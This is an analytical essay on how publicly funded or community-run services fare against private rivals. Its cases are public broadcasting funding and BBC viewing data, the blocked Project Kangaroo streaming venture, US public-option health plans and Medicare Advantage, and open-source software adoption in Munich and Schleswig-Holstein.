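At WNIN in Evansville, Indiana, extra donations replaced about a fifth of the lost public funding. The station lost about $1.5 million in state and federal money, roughly half its budget. Its members gave a little over $1 million, about 40% more than usual, an increase of around $300,000. WNIN still expected to end the year with a surplus, but it had laid off 20% of its staff and received grants from a temporary fund that several philanthropies had set up.

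Some conservative critics argued that people who value public broadcasting can pay for it themselves, and Folkenflik concedes that the year's events seem to support them. NPR had 242 member stations, only two fewer than a year earlier, after it cut the fees it charges them. But this evidence covers only one year, when anger was high. The head of KCRW in Los Angeles said donations were already drifting back towards their old level, and the temporary fund will run out.

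The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections reopened the question of federal funding for public broadcasting. According to *Public Media Funding Is Coming Back* (2026), a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, Democrats in Congress must decide whether to revive the old system or build one better suited to how people now get their media. A revived CPB would again depend on each new Congress for its funding.

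### How the measure changes the BBC's result

The BBC kept its funding, so its figures show how a well-financed public service does against large private rivals. In January 2026 several outlets reported that YouTube had overtaken it, using data from Barb, the British television ratings agency. Barb had begun publishing YouTube's total reach only the previous October, so its data can't show when YouTube took the lead. The figures below come from Cross-Kovoor (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Barb's Data*, and Eastern Eye's *YouTube overtakes BBC in UK viewing for the first time*.

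| Measure | BBC | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| People who watched at least three minutes in a row, December 2025 | 50.8 million | 51.9 million |
| People who watched at least fifteen minutes, monthly average for 2025 | 47 million | 40.8 million |
| Average viewing per day, December 2025 | 48 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Share of all viewing that Barb could identify, December 2025 | 19.75% | 17.02% |
| People reached on television sets only, December 2025 | 50 million | 37.5 million |
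| Share of viewing on television sets, December 2025 | 19.2% | 8.73% |

YouTube leads on one of six measures. The BBC objects that a three-minute threshold favours short videos. It prefers a fifteen-minute threshold, which favours a broadcaster whose programmes last half an hour or more. Viewing time is fairer because it doesn't depend on a threshold, and the BBC's lead on that measure is modest, except on television sets. The totals also overlap, since the BBC puts many of its videos on YouTube.

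In the United States, YouTube has had the largest share of viewing on television sets of any company since February 2025. In Britain it is behind the BBC and ITV.

Viewers are about as likely to turn first to Netflix as to the BBC when looking for something to watch. Ofcom (2026) reports that 26% usually choose Netflix first, 25% the BBC and 15% ITV, and says the one-point gap between the first two is not statistically significant. This habit may depend partly on which app a television displays first, and the answers don't measure how long people watch. Netflix had the two most-watched programmes of 2025, while the BBC had eight of the top ten in the first three months of 2026.

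Fewer people are watching British broadcasters, including the BBC. In an average week of 2025, 70% of people watched at least fifteen minutes from any British broadcaster, down from 73% in 2024 and 78% in 2022. The share fell in every age group, including people over 75. Viewing on broadcasters' own streaming services, such as iPlayer and ITVX, grew by 9% in a year, but not enough to offset the loss. The weekly figure covers private as well as public broadcasters, so it points to a move away from broadcasting and doesn't show that viewers object to public governance. Commercial broadcasters' revenue also fell in 2025, from £4.98 billion to £4.83 billion.

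Viewers who remain are mostly content. Ofcom found that seven in ten viewers of public service broadcasters, which include ITV and Channel 4 as well as the BBC, were satisfied with them, and 72% thought their programmes were creative and of high quality. Among people who get news from broadcast television, 65% gave it at least seven out of ten for trustworthiness, compared with 51% for search engines or AI and 39% for social media and video sites, each rated by the people who use them for news. Because Ofcom asked only current users, the results leave out anyone who stopped watching because they were dissatisfied. Even so, they show that a service can have high trust and still lose viewers.

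### Project Kangaroo

British broadcasters anticipated the move to streaming. In November 2007 the BBC's commercial arm, BBC Worldwide, agreed with ITV and Channel 4 to build a joint video-on-demand service called Project Kangaroo. Each partner would contribute a minimum number of hours from its archive, and the service would be the main outlet for that material. According to informitv's *Commission concludes Kangaroo restricts competition* (2008), the partners wanted to compete with powerful rivals and keep other distributors from coming between them and their viewers. They said most of the material would be free and that they would not keep the programmes exclusive.

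A joint venture between competitors can count as a merger under British law. In June 2008 the Office of Fair Trading, which then handled the first stage of merger review, sent the plan to the Competition Commission for a full investigation. Out-Law News, a legal news service, reported that the Office was concerned a combined library could let the partners charge more to other services and to viewers who rented or bought programmes. The Commission had to extend its timetable in August because the partners were still negotiating details of the venture. The project's head left for Microsoft in November.

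The Commission blocked Kangaroo on February 4, 2009. It set out its reasons in Competition Commission's *'Project Kangaroo'* (2009), and they run as follows:

1. British viewers particularly value British programmes and don't regard others as a good substitute.
2. The three partners controlled the vast majority of those programmes, so any rival video-on-demand service would need licences from them.
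3. Once they owned a service together, they would gain by charging rivals too much for licences or refusing them.
4. Without the venture, the three would compete with each other, and viewers would get better services as a result.

The Commission considered allowing the venture on conditions, such as requiring it to license programmes to rivals on fair terms. The partners offered to stop the venture selling programmes to other services and to keep commercially sensitive information separate. The Commission concluded that each partner would still make its own licensing decisions with the joint service's interests in mind. It also thought viewers could get the same benefits from projects that did less damage to competition.

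The partners did not appeal. *Kangaroo shot down by Competition Commission* (Mann, 2009) reported that the venture's staff of about 50 would disband. The venture had cost an estimated £30 million, including more than £9 million from BBC Worldwide and a £12 million loss that ITV expected to write off. Channel 4 then legally undertook not to take control of the BBC's and ITV's on-demand businesses together without permission (Competition Commission, *Notice of Acceptance of final undertakings*, 2009). The undertaking ran for five years, until June 2014, and by then Netflix had been selling subscriptions in Britain for more than two years.

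Arqiva, which runs Britain's television transmitters, bought Kangaroo's technology in July 2009. It was the only bidder left, according to informitv's *Arqiva buys Kangaroo to prepare for online market* (2009). Arqiva used the technology for a service called SeeSaw, which it put up for sale in January 2011 without finding a buyer. In June, just before SeeSaw was due to close, a group of investors agreed to take a 75% stake. They seem never to have paid, and Advanced Television's *VoD service SeeSaw closes* (2011) reported the final closure that October.

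Regulators did allow some cooperation between broadcasters. In 2010 the Office of Fair Trading let the BBC, ITV, Channel 4, Channel 5 and two telecoms companies go ahead with Project Canvas, a common technical standard for internet television. The difference, Out-Law News reported, was that the partners would not pool their programmes.

### Would Kangaroo have rivalled Netflix?

By 2018 many people in British television regretted the decision to block Kangaroo. Steve Unger, an Ofcom board member, called it a "tragedy" (Mann, 2018, *Ofcom exec*). The BBC's *Can a new Kangaroo transform British TV?*, also from 2018, described a consensus among regulators, ministers and industry figures that the block had done Britain serious harm. The BBC was not a neutral judge, since it had been one of the partners, but the same analysis called it "obtuse" to say that Britain could have had Netflix.

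The case for Kangaroo is that it might have opened in 2009, about three years before Netflix reached Britain, with the programmes that the Commission itself found British viewers valued most. Most of it would have been free, so viewers could have tried it without giving up anything else.

There are stronger reasons to doubt that Kangaroo would have become a global rival. Netflix generally owns worldwide rights to its programmes, so it can spread their cost over customers in many countries and keep them available indefinitely. The BBC often shares the cost of its programmes with others, who keep some of the rights, and in 2018 much of what was on iPlayer still disappeared after a month. Kangaroo's partners had spent £30 million on a planned outlet for archive programmes in Britain, whereas by 2018 Netflix, Amazon and other services were spending billions on new programmes, with Amazon reportedly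 having spent a billion dollars on a single show.

The partners would also have had to agree on each step while competing with each other for viewers and, in the case of ITV and Channel 4, for advertising. Each had its own website or streaming service to promote. They were still negotiating the terms nine months after signing.

Two later services offer some evidence, though neither closely matches Kangaroo. SeeSaw had Kangaroo's technology and closed in 2011, but the partners had not committed their archives to it as their main outlet. In 2019 ITV and the BBC launched a joint British service, BritBox, which stayed small until ITV merged it into ITVX. But BritBox charged a subscription fee and arrived more than seven years after Netflix. By then even supporters of a joint service had modest hopes, and a columnist at The Media Leader thought that one might have "the clout to at least be noticed".

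More plausibly, Kangaroo would have given Britain a strong domestic service a few years before the broadcasters' separate services became popular. The Commission was partly right to expect separate services to develop. British broadcasters' streaming services now offer more than 60,000 hours of British programmes, more than the subscription and advertising-funded streaming services combined. But because the Commission treated British programmes as a market of their own, it gave little weight to competition from American companies. Netflix later began making British programmes itself, including *Adolescence*, one of its two biggest hits in Britain in 2025.

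A new joint service would not necessarily meet the same fate. Cardell (2026), who heads the Competition and Markets Authority, the Commission's successor, told the government in *CMA Response to DCMS letter re television and advertising markets* that its past merger decisions do not bind the authority and that it looks at how a market is likely to develop over several years. Of the 881 deals the authority considered in 2025, it sent four for in-depth investigation and blocked one.

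### Approval tests and crowding-out

Any large company might have faced the merger review that stopped Kangaroo. The BBC must also apply a public interest test to its new services and to significant changes in existing ones. It sets out what the public would gain and examines whether the change would harm fair competition. The gain must be large enough to justify any such harm. Ofcom can then carry out its own assessment and approve the change, attach conditions or stop it.

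The BBC needed Ofcom's approval to keep programmes on iPlayer for longer than thirty days. Frontier Economics, a consultancy that assessed the effect on competitors, noted that the change was meant to match what rival services already offered. Ofcom approved it in 2019, letting programmes stay up for a year as standard. Netflix never needed such permission. Waiting for approval harms a public service most when the market is changing quickly, because viewers form new habits in the meantime.

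Supporters of such tests argue that a service with guaranteed public money can crowd out private ones. Suppose a company could run a good archive service for £5 a month. If the BBC offers a similar one, viewers have already paid for it through the licence fee, so many will choose it even if they slightly prefer the company's. The company may close, or never open, although it could have run a better service at lower cost. Viewers then have less choice and depend on a broadcaster whose income ministers can cut. A government that offered a free AI assistant alongside paid ones would face the same objection.

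One reply is that charging for a programme shuts out people the broadcaster could have served at almost no extra cost. Another is that a public rival may reduce private firms' income by pushing them to lower their prices or improve their service, as happened with TDS in Monticello. Falling private revenue doesn't show whether this is the cause, so a regulator has to look at what customers end up with.

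British market figures give little support to the strong version of the crowding-out claim. Revenue from commercial television and online video rose by 7% in 2025, to £18.4 billion, and subscription revenue rose by more than £1 billion, to £11.4 billion. About 70% of households pay for at least one streaming service, although iPlayer costs licence holders nothing extra. Commercial radio, which has competed with the BBC for half a century, has 55% of all listening hours, and its revenue rose from £651 million to £674 million in 2025. Commercial broadcasters lost revenue, but Ofcom attributes that to falling income from traditional television advertising, which the BBC does not sell in Britain.

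These totals don't measure how large the private market would be without the BBC. They also provide little information about small firms, which are more likely than Netflix to abandon a plan when a free public service appears. The BBC may have crowded out some private companies in particular niches, but the evidence shows that private companies can still attract customers alongside a well-funded public broadcaster.

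## Price, risk selection and sales channels: public options in health insurance

Americans usually have one main health insurance plan at a time, so choosing a private plan generally means forgoing a public one, whereas a viewer can use both the BBC and Netflix. Insurers' costs also vary widely between customers. A member with cancer may cost an insurer many times as much as a healthy one, while a city network spends about the same on each new subscriber. A public plan can therefore be as well run as its rivals and still have to charge more because its members are sicker.

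### What buyers compare, and who sells to them

The Affordable Care Act (ACA) of 2010 created online marketplaces where people can buy insurance if they don't get it from an employer or a government programme. Plans come in tiers named after metals. Bronze plans have a low monthly price, or premium, but members pay more when they need care. Gold plans are the reverse, and silver plans are in between.

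Buyers look at a plan's premium, its charges for care, and whether their doctors are in its network, meaning under contract with the insurer. A low premium and a wide network are hard to combine because an insurer lowers its premium mainly by paying hospitals and doctors less, and they can refuse to join if the pay is too low.

Federal subsidies affect who gains from a public plan's lower price. The government sets a tax credit so that a household pays a fixed share of its income for the second-cheapest silver plan in its area. Suppose that plan costs $500 a month and the household's share is $150. The credit is then $350, which the household may spend on any plan, so it pays $110 for a public plan priced at $460. If rivals respond by cutting prices until the second-cheapest silver plan also costs $460, the credit falls to $310 and the household pays $150 for the public plan. The federal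 government keeps the saving, and only buyers without a credit gain from the lower price. A state can apply to receive the federal saving. Colorado got $339 million this way in 2025 for its public option and a separate programme that covers part of insurers' largest claims.

Many buyers rely on others to explain all this. Brokers earn commissions from insurers, and assisters work for community organisations and are not allowed to recommend particular plans. According to Connect for Health Colorado's *Open Enrollment Report for Plan Year 2026* (2026), more than 187,000 of the state's 286,501 customers enrolled with help from a broker, an assister or both.

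### How risk selection raises a premium

In a hypothetical market, 1,000 people choose between a public and a private plan. Nine hundred are healthy and cost $3,000 a year each, and 100 are sick and cost $33,000 each. The average cost is $6,000 a year, or $500 a month. If both plans enrolled the same mix of people, both could charge $500 a month, ignoring administrative costs and profit.

Now suppose that each plan enrols 500 people, but the public plan's network includes the best cancer hospital, so 70 of the 100 sick people choose it. Its members cost $3.6 million a year, or $600 a month each. The private plan's members cost $2.4 million, or $400 a month each. A given patient costs the same in either plan, yet the public plan has to charge $200 a month more. If 200 of its healthy members then leave for the private plan, the public premium rises to $833 and the private one falls to $357.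 This gives the remaining healthy members even more reason to leave, a process economists call a death spiral.

Risk adjustment is meant to prevent this. In the ACA markets, plans with healthier members pay plans with sicker ones. Each member has a risk score, a prediction of cost based on age, sex and recorded diagnoses. Before anyone leaves, the private plan's members have a predicted cost of $4,800 each, which is $1,200 below the market average. The private plan therefore pays the public plan $1,200 for each of its own 500 members, or $600,000, and both plans can charge $500 a month.

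The payment depends on accurate records. If the private plan records a serious illness for 20 of its healthy members, its average predicted cost rises to $6,000 and the market average to $6,600. It then owes only $300,000, and the premiums become $550 for the public plan and $450 for the private one. Risk scores also miss differences between people with the same diagnosis. One person with diabetes may see a doctor every month and another hardly ever, and a plan that attracts patients who rarely see a doctor gains even if its records are accurate.

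### Washington, Colorado and Nevada

While drafting the ACA, Congress considered and rejected a plan that the government would fund and run. Three states have since created plans known as public options, but private insurers run them, collecting the premiums and paying the claims. All three states try to hold down prices, and Washington and Colorado also set the benefits.

| | Washington (Cascade Select) | Colorado (Colorado Option) | Nevada (Battle Born State Plans) |
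|---|---|---|---|
| First sold for | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
| Insurers offering it | Those the state selects | All in the individual market | Three of eight |
| Share of marketplace sign-ups, first year | 1% | 13% | 10% |
| Share of marketplace sign-ups, 2026 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Sign-ups, 2026 | About 116,000 | 138,548 | 10,762 |

These figures count everyone who chose a plan, including some who never paid for it. In Washington, about 290,000 people signed up for 2026, but only about 250,000 had paid-up coverage in February, according to ACA Signups' *Washington*, an analysis of the marketplace's data.

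Washington State's public option had trouble getting hospitals to take part. KFF Health News' *Nevada Debuts Public Option Amid Tumultuous Federal Changes to Health Care* reports that only 1% of marketplace customers chose it in 2021, and that lawmakers then required hospitals to contract with at least one public option plan by 2023. Sign-ups rose from 8,000 to 27,000 for 2023. The Washington State Health Care Authority, which selects the insurers, credits other changes in *Enrollment triples in Washington's Cascade Select Public Option*, namely tougher competition between bidders, targets for what insurers pay hospitals and doctors, and a new state subsidy for people on low incomes. All these changes came at about the same time, so the enrolment figures don't show how much each one contributed. The plans also became more widely available and cheaper relative to other plans. The authority's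 *Cascade Select (public option)* reports that they were on sale in 19 of the state's 39 counties in 2021 and 37 in 2024, and that the number of counties where they had the cheapest silver plan rose from 13 to 31 in a year.

Congress let a temporary increase in the federal tax credits expire at the end of 2025. That March, Washington State had adopted a rule making insurers raise the price of silver plans, which increased the remaining credits because they are tied to silver premiums. Gold plans became better value for many people, and their share of sign-ups rose from 18.5% to 52.6%. *Washington Individual Market* (2026), a summary of marketplace data by the insurer Premera, reports that Cascade Select's market share rose from 30% to 40% in the same year. More than half of all members are now with the two insurers that sell the cheapest public option plans in most counties. *As WA open enrollment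 begins, far fewer than expected have lost coverage* (Goldstein-Street, 2026) reports that premiums will rise by more than 22% on average for 2027, so customers will have good reason to keep looking for the cheapest plan.

Colorado avoided Washington's slow start by requiring every insurer in the individual market to sell the state's public option. The plan has the same benefits whichever insurer sells it, including free primary care and mental health visits. The state also told insurers to cut premiums to 5% below their 2021 level, adjusted for medical inflation, then to 10% and 15% below it in the next two years. If an insurer misses its target, the insurance commissioner can hold a hearing and set the rates it pays a hospital, but not below 155% of Medicare's rates.

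Insurers missed the targets, but a state-commissioned evaluation, *Analysis of the Colorado Option* (Pohl, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), found some savings. It compared people who chose the Colorado Option with similar people who never did, before and after the option began. Premiums before subsidies were $33 a month lower for bronze plans, $18 for silver and $14 for gold. Members also spent about $222 (15%) less a year out of pocket. The out-of-pocket estimate is weaker because future members spent $1,502 in 2022, against about $980 for the comparison group, and people with unusually high spending in one year often spend less later anyway.

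That earlier spending suggests the plan may have attracted people who needed more care, as in the example, though its members were slightly younger than other customers. Risk adjustment applies to these plans, and every insurer has to sell one, so sicker members are unlikely to ruin any one insurer.

Pohl and colleagues also held two focus groups with a total of 16 customers. Participants chose plans for their cost, benefits and doctors, whether or not they picked the Colorado Option, and some had picked it without realising. A broker told the researchers that all customers care about "is the coverage and price". Sixteen people are too few to represent the state, but neither their answers nor the enrolment figures suggest that buyers avoid a plan because the state designed it.

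The plan did much worse among small employers. In 2025 it covered only 850 people in a small-group market that had about 175,000 members in 2024. Small businesses often hadn't heard of it, and some had to ask for it by name. Some insurers limited what brokers could offer until the state banned the practice. One broker said the plan's richer benefits could make it more expensive for small businesses, and had stopped quoting it because other plans were more popular. Employees also couldn't use the marketplace tax credits. The same state designed both versions of the plan, so the gap shows how much enrollment depends on subsidies and on how plans are sold.

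Nevada expected about 35,000 people to join its public option plans, but only 10,762 did. Officials had made the forecast before the federal credits shrank. The state requires premiums 15% below a benchmark silver plan within four years, and insurers planned to meet that target by cutting brokers' commissions. Brokers objected, and the marketplace promised them a flat fee instead. Inertia probably hurt the plans too. *1 in 5 Nevadans using state marketplace enroll in new public option* (Becker's) reports that about 20% of people who actively chose a plan picked the public option. That would mean roughly half of the marketplace's 104,000 customers renewed without choosing, which kept them out of the new plans.

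### The non-profit CO-OPs

Congress also tried to create competitors that would answer to their members. The ACA provided loans for non-profit insurers called Consumer Operated and Oriented Plans, or CO-OPs. The government lent about $2.4 billion to 24 of them, and 23 went on to sell insurance. Twelve had closed by early 2016, and by 2021 only three were left, in Maine, Wisconsin and Montana.

Most CO-OPs set their first premiums without any record of what their members would cost. CoOportunity Health, which served Iowa and Nebraska, had planned for fewer than 20,000 members and signed up more than 100,000. Its premiums were too low, so its growth made its losses worse, and regulators took it over at the end of 2014. Other CO-OPs had too few members. The federal health department's inspector general found in 2015 that enrolment was well below forecast at 13 of the 23 CO-OPs, and that 21 had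 lost money in 2014.

Federal payments then fell short. Under a temporary scheme called risk corridors, the government was to collect money from insurers whose claims were unexpectedly low and pay those whose claims were unexpectedly high. Insurers were owed $2.87 billion for 2014, but the health department paid only 12.6 cents on the dollar because Congress had barred it from using other funds to cover a shortfall. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the government owed the full amount, too late for most CO-OPs. Risk adjustment also hurt some CO-OPs, because new insurers had few records of their members' diagnoses, which made those members appear healthier than they were.

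The law also barred CO-OPs from spending their federal loans on marketing, and the loan terms made it hard to raise private capital. Oscar, a private insurer founded in 2012, also lost heavily in its first years of selling ACA plans, but investors kept putting in money. The CO-OPs' collapse is therefore better evidence of the harm done by thin capital and unreliable payments than of customers' dislike of non-profits.

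### Traditional Medicare and its private rival

Americans can join Medicare at 65, and most who make no choice end up in Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. They can instead join a private Medicare Advantage plan, which receives a fixed amount from the government for each member. Although Traditional Medicare is the default, most people with both hospital and medical cover are now in private plans. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC, 2026), which advises Congress, reports that the private plans' share of this group rose from 26% in 2011 to 55% in 2026, when they had 35.5 million members.

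According to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), private Medicare plans must cap what a member pays out of pocket each year, while Traditional Medicare has no cap unless the patient buys extra insurance. Many private plans also add dental, eye or hearing care. In return, members accept a limited network of doctors and hospitals and often need the plan's approval before treatment. People in MedPAC's focus groups named the extra benefits as their main reason for joining.

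Medicare pays for most of these extras. It gives plans rebates that average $2,660 a member in 2026. Plans expect to spend 38% of that money on services Medicare doesn't cover and 26% on lowering members' charges for care. MedPAC estimates that Medicare will spend $76 billion, or 14%, more on Medicare Advantage members this year than it would if they were in Traditional Medicare. That is about $2,100 a member, roughly four-fifths of the average rebate.

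MedPAC breaks the $76 billion down as follows:

- Private plans attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict, which adds $57 billion.
- Plans record more diagnoses than doctors in Traditional Medicare do, which adds $22 billion, even after a standard deduction for this.
- Without those two effects, the plans would have cost about $3 billion less than Traditional Medicare.

Both effects appear in the example above, but Traditional Medicare doesn't go into a death spiral because it doesn't have to raise its own premium by the full amount. Taxpayers cover most of the difference, and every Medicare member pays some of it through premiums that are about $175 a year higher. People who stay in Traditional Medicare therefore help pay for benefits they don't receive.

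Insurers dispute the estimate. Buck's memo *MedPAC* (2026), written for the industry-backed Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare, which put the excess in recorded diagnoses at only 1.5 to 2%. An industry statement in Becker's *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* says MedPAC ignores the greater value of private plans. USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) defends MedPAC's method as transparent and regularly reviewed. Even if the $22 billion attributed to diagnoses were zero, MedPAC's estimate would still be $54 billion. A serious challenge would have to show that private plans' members don't cost less than their risk scores predict.

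MedPAC's estimate of the overpayment fell from 20% for 2025 to 14% for 2026, mainly because Medicare finished phasing in a stricter scoring formula. Rebates still reached a record, and the private plans' share stayed at 55%. The plans' benefits, and therefore their appeal to members, have not yet shrunk with the overpayment.

Marketing probably helps private plans too. An agent can earn more than $600 for signing up a new Medicare Advantage member, but earns no commission when someone stays in Traditional Medicare unless the agent sells them a supplemental policy. Leaving a private plan can also be hard, because in most states, after a trial period, insurers can refuse to sell a supplemental policy to someone in poor health.

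Public payment to private insurers is the most persuasive of these explanations, because it funds the benefits that agents advertise. A government can therefore run a popular service and still lose users by paying its private rival more.

### Do public plans lower their rivals' prices?

A public plan with few members may still benefit everyone else if it makes private insurers cut their prices, as Monticello's network made TDS cut the price of its telephone service. There is little evidence that the state public options have done this. In Washington, average premiums rose by 3% for Cascade Select and 9% for other plans in 2024, so rivals didn't match the lower price that year. In Colorado, average silver premiums rose by 19% in 2023, the public option's first year, and by 13% in 2024, though Pohl and colleagues point to other causes, including a rebound in the use of care after the pandemic.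 Their estimates of the savings can't show whether rivals cut prices, because they compare the public option's members with its rivals' customers. If rivals had cut prices in response, the estimated savings would be too small.

A 2025 study described by KFF Health News found that marketplace coverage in Colorado became more affordable for people with subsidies and more expensive for those without. People without subsidies pay the full premium, so one would expect their costs to have fallen if the public option had pushed down prices across the market.

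Hospital prices changed only slightly. Pohl and colleagues compared 26 insurer-hospital pairs that had negotiated lower rates after the state began the hearing process with other pairs. The median payment for a day in hospital fell from $4,365 to $4,304 in the first group and rose from $3,514 to $3,563 in the second. Each change is about 1.4%, small enough to be due to chance.

Medicare's prices have had a larger effect. A hospital outside a Medicare Advantage plan's network must generally accept Traditional Medicare's rate for treating the plan's members, so the plan has little reason to agree to much more. Researchers at the Congressional Budget Office found that in 2013, three large insurers' Medicare Advantage plans paid hospitals about what Medicare did, while the same companies' commercial plans paid 89% more. Traditional Medicare's rates therefore limit what the private plans pay,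 even though it is losing members to them.

That restraint is weaker where a plan can't easily do without a supplier. A few companies dominate dialysis, the treatment for kidney failure, and in 2022 Medicare Advantage plans paid 22% more for it than Traditional Medicare did, down from 28% more in 2020. MedPAC suggests the gap narrowed partly because regulators dropped a rule on how many dialysis centres a plan's network had to include, which made it easier for plans to turn down a high price.

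## Usability and upkeep: community software

Price shaped much of what happened in health insurance, but it can't explain why few people use free office software. LibreOffice, a set of programs for documents and spreadsheets, is free, yet most large employers still pay for a commercial equivalent. Volunteers can build widely used software, since they started Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's web servers. A common explanation is that community projects do well at the underlying code but less well at the interface, the part people see and operate.

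### Why volunteers neglect the interface

*The usability of open source software* (Nichols and Twidale, 2003) was the first paper to set out this explanation in full. Open-source software is software whose code is published under an open licence. By 2003 volunteers had written the leading web server program, Apache, but the average computer user directly used only commercial products.

A community project often begins when a programmer needs a tool, writes it and shares it with people who have the same need. Because the builders are also the users, they don't have to find out what a beginner wants. Greenstone, a program for building digital libraries, confused ordinary users because it followed the programmers' convention of showing no message when a command succeeds.

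Design work is also hard to divide among volunteers. Programmers can repair one part of a program without touching the rest, so hundreds of people who never meet can each contribute a little. But an interface has to be consistent, so a change to one screen may require changes to many others. If ten volunteers each redesigned one screen, users might have to learn ten ways of saving a file. Nichols and Twidale noted that communities do better with tasks that stand alone, such as translating menus or automating a difficult installation.

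Volunteers choose their own tasks, and they earn other programmers' respect by adding a feature or speeding up the code, rarely by rewording an error message. A company that loses sales because its product is confusing can hire a designer with authority over the programmers, but a volunteer project has no sales to lose and usually no money to hire anyone. Volunteer projects also struggle to find people to answer support calls, test with beginners and advertise, because few people do these things for pleasure.

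Nichols and Twidale admitted that these hypotheses would be hard to prove. They knew of only one study that compared an open-source program with a commercial rival. They also listed other possible reasons for low use, including habit, people's existing files and employers' purchasing decisions.

### What later studies found

Programmers cared about usability more than their reputation suggested. Terry, Kay and Lafreniere (2009) interviewed 27 people from 11 projects for *Perceptions and Practices of Usability in the Free/Open Source Software (FOSS) Community*. The interviewees' definitions of usability matched those in textbooks, but only two people mentioned understanding what users need, and both had studied human-centred computing.

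The interviews also showed that developers improved usability mainly because they valued praise from a small circle of expert users who followed the project closely. A large audience could put them off, because it brought more bug reports, requests and complaints. Unlike a company, which earns money from each new customer, a volunteer may get only more unpaid work from each new user. Some projects may therefore have few ordinary users partly because their developers do not want more.

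Wang, Cheng and Guo (2020), in *How Do Open Source Software Contributors Perceive and Address Usability?*, surveyed contributors to programs with graphical interfaces. Of the 84 who gave usable answers, 63 associated usability with qualities of the system, such as efficiency or consistency, and 25 with characteristics of its users. Most learned about usability problems from bug trackers, which ordinary users seldom visit. Only four had used formal methods such as structured tests with users. The researchers had contacted 1,180 people, and those who care about usability were probably more likely to reply, so contributors as a whole may pay it even less attention.

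Few designers take part in these discussions. In *Untold Stories*, Sanei and Cheng (2025) identified the occupations of 180 people who had reported usability problems in five projects. Of these, 121 were developers and four were designers or other usability specialists. Lack of money can't be the whole reason, because the five projects included Microsoft's VSCode and Google's Colab. Sanei and Cheng acknowledge that such specialists may discuss their work elsewhere. All five projects make tools for programmers and data scientists, so the sample is weak evidence about software for the general public.

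Designers have their own reasons for avoiding open-source projects. *What If We Work Together?* (Hozhabri Nezhad, Guo and Cheng, 2026) analysed 65 discussions on two online forums. Designers wrote that developers undervalued their contributions, and some worried about losing copyright. One wrote that after designers had struggled to be recognised as a profession, open-source projects expected them to work for free.

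None of these studies measured how many users a project lost because of its interface. Munich provides better evidence, because the city moved thousands of office workers to community software and recorded their complaints.

### Munich's move to Linux and back

Munich's council voted in 2003 to replace Windows on the city's computers because Microsoft was ending support for the version the city used and the council wanted independence from software companies. According to Interoperable Europe's *Limux* (2008), the city had about 14,000 computers, 170 applications and 17 separate IT centres with different ways of working. The city hoped to have the new system, LiMux, on most computers by 2008.

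Jähne, who managed releases for LiMux, Munich's move from Microsoft software to Linux, dates the project's real start to 2006 and its successful end to 2013, when it covered about 15,000 computers (*Late Lessons Learned LiMux*, 2024). Staff had built their own routines around Microsoft's programs, including elaborate spreadsheets and templates that they copied from one another. Jähne concluded that a city making this change is replacing most of its working procedures, which is much harder than replacing a word processor. The city still needs the money it once spent on licences to pay specialists to adapt and support the software.

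The city estimated that LiMux would cost €23 million and the Microsoft alternative €34 million. Linux Today's *No Microsoft, open source software really is cheaper, insists Munich* reported that a study HP produced for Microsoft put LiMux at €60.6 million and the alternative at €17 million. The city had priced an alternative that included Windows 7, while HP had priced the older Windows XP, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2014. Microsoft would not release HP's study, so outsiders could not check it. According to CIO, the city replied that the study had left out almost €7 million in licence fees.

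File formats caused lasting trouble. By 2018 LibreOffice was on about 30,000 of the city's installations, and City of Munich's *Umstieg von LibreOffice auf Microsoft Office* (2018), a paper for the council, describes the results:

- Documents that outside bodies had made in Microsoft Office often lost their formatting in LibreOffice, and some became unusable.
- Saving a spreadsheet in the other program regularly damaged the file.
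- Suppliers of specialist software usually built in a connection to Microsoft Office and charged extra for one to LibreOffice. When the city wanted a new environmental information system, no supplier offered a LibreOffice connection as standard.
- The city often ran an outdated version of LibreOffice because other programs depended on it, so staff missed later improvements.

The last of these problems is a failure of upkeep, and more designers might not have helped. The others come from a network effect. The value of an office program depends on what everyone else uses, so a better interface would not have solved them either.

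In February 2017 Munich's council voted to return to Windows, and the ruling coalition of Social Democrats and conservatives confirmed the plan that November. Anne Hübner, a Social Democrat councillor, told The Register that users were unhappy and that about half of the city's roughly 800 programs did not run on Linux (*Munich council*, 2017). A conservative councillor said the city had had huge difficulties communicating with other authorities.

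Supporters of LiMux blamed politics. The mayor, Dieter Reiter, had commissioned a report from Accenture, a consultancy and Microsoft partner. The KDE community, whose software Munich used, called Reiter a self-proclaimed Microsoft fan who had helped the company move its offices to the city. Yet Accenture found that the most important problems were organisational. According to The Document Foundation, the non-profit behind LibreOffice, Accenture advised offering both Windows and LiMux, and 15% of users said they had severe problems with Microsoft Office. Softpedia (2017) reported that Munich's IT chief also saw no technical reason to leave Linux.

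The council went further than its consultants had advised, so politics clearly mattered. But compatibility problems had been undermining LiMux for years before the vote. By November 2017 about 40% of the city's 30,000 users already had Windows machines, and departments kept buying Microsoft Office because their specialist programs required it.

Phoronix's *The Maß Is Empty* put the cost of returning to Windows at €49.3 million. The 2018 paper recommended replacing LibreOffice as well, although it estimated that this would cost about €22.7 million more by 2023 than keeping both office programs. It gave no estimate for using LibreOffice alone, because it held that the city had never managed to do so and never could.

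### Schleswig-Holstein tries again

The northern German state of Schleswig-Holstein is now attempting the same change on a larger scale. A Green minister announced the strategy in 2020, and a Christian Democrat, Dirk Schrödter, has continued it (Tonekaboni and Wölbert, 2025, *Der offene Norden*). In April 2024 the cabinet made LibreOffice the standard for about 30,000 state employees. Its stated reasons include rising licence costs and dependence on a few foreign companies.

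Progress differs widely between programs. The figures below come from the state's digital ministry, heise online (2026), and slides published by DIHK, the German chambers of commerce.

| Change | Progress | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Office to LibreOffice | Almost 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration | Late 2025 |
| Microsoft's email system to Open-Xchange | 41,500 mailboxes | November 2025 |
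| Microsoft's file-sharing system to Nextcloud | Over 12,000 users | November 2025 |
| Windows to Linux | Over 200 staff in the State Chancellery | September 2026 |

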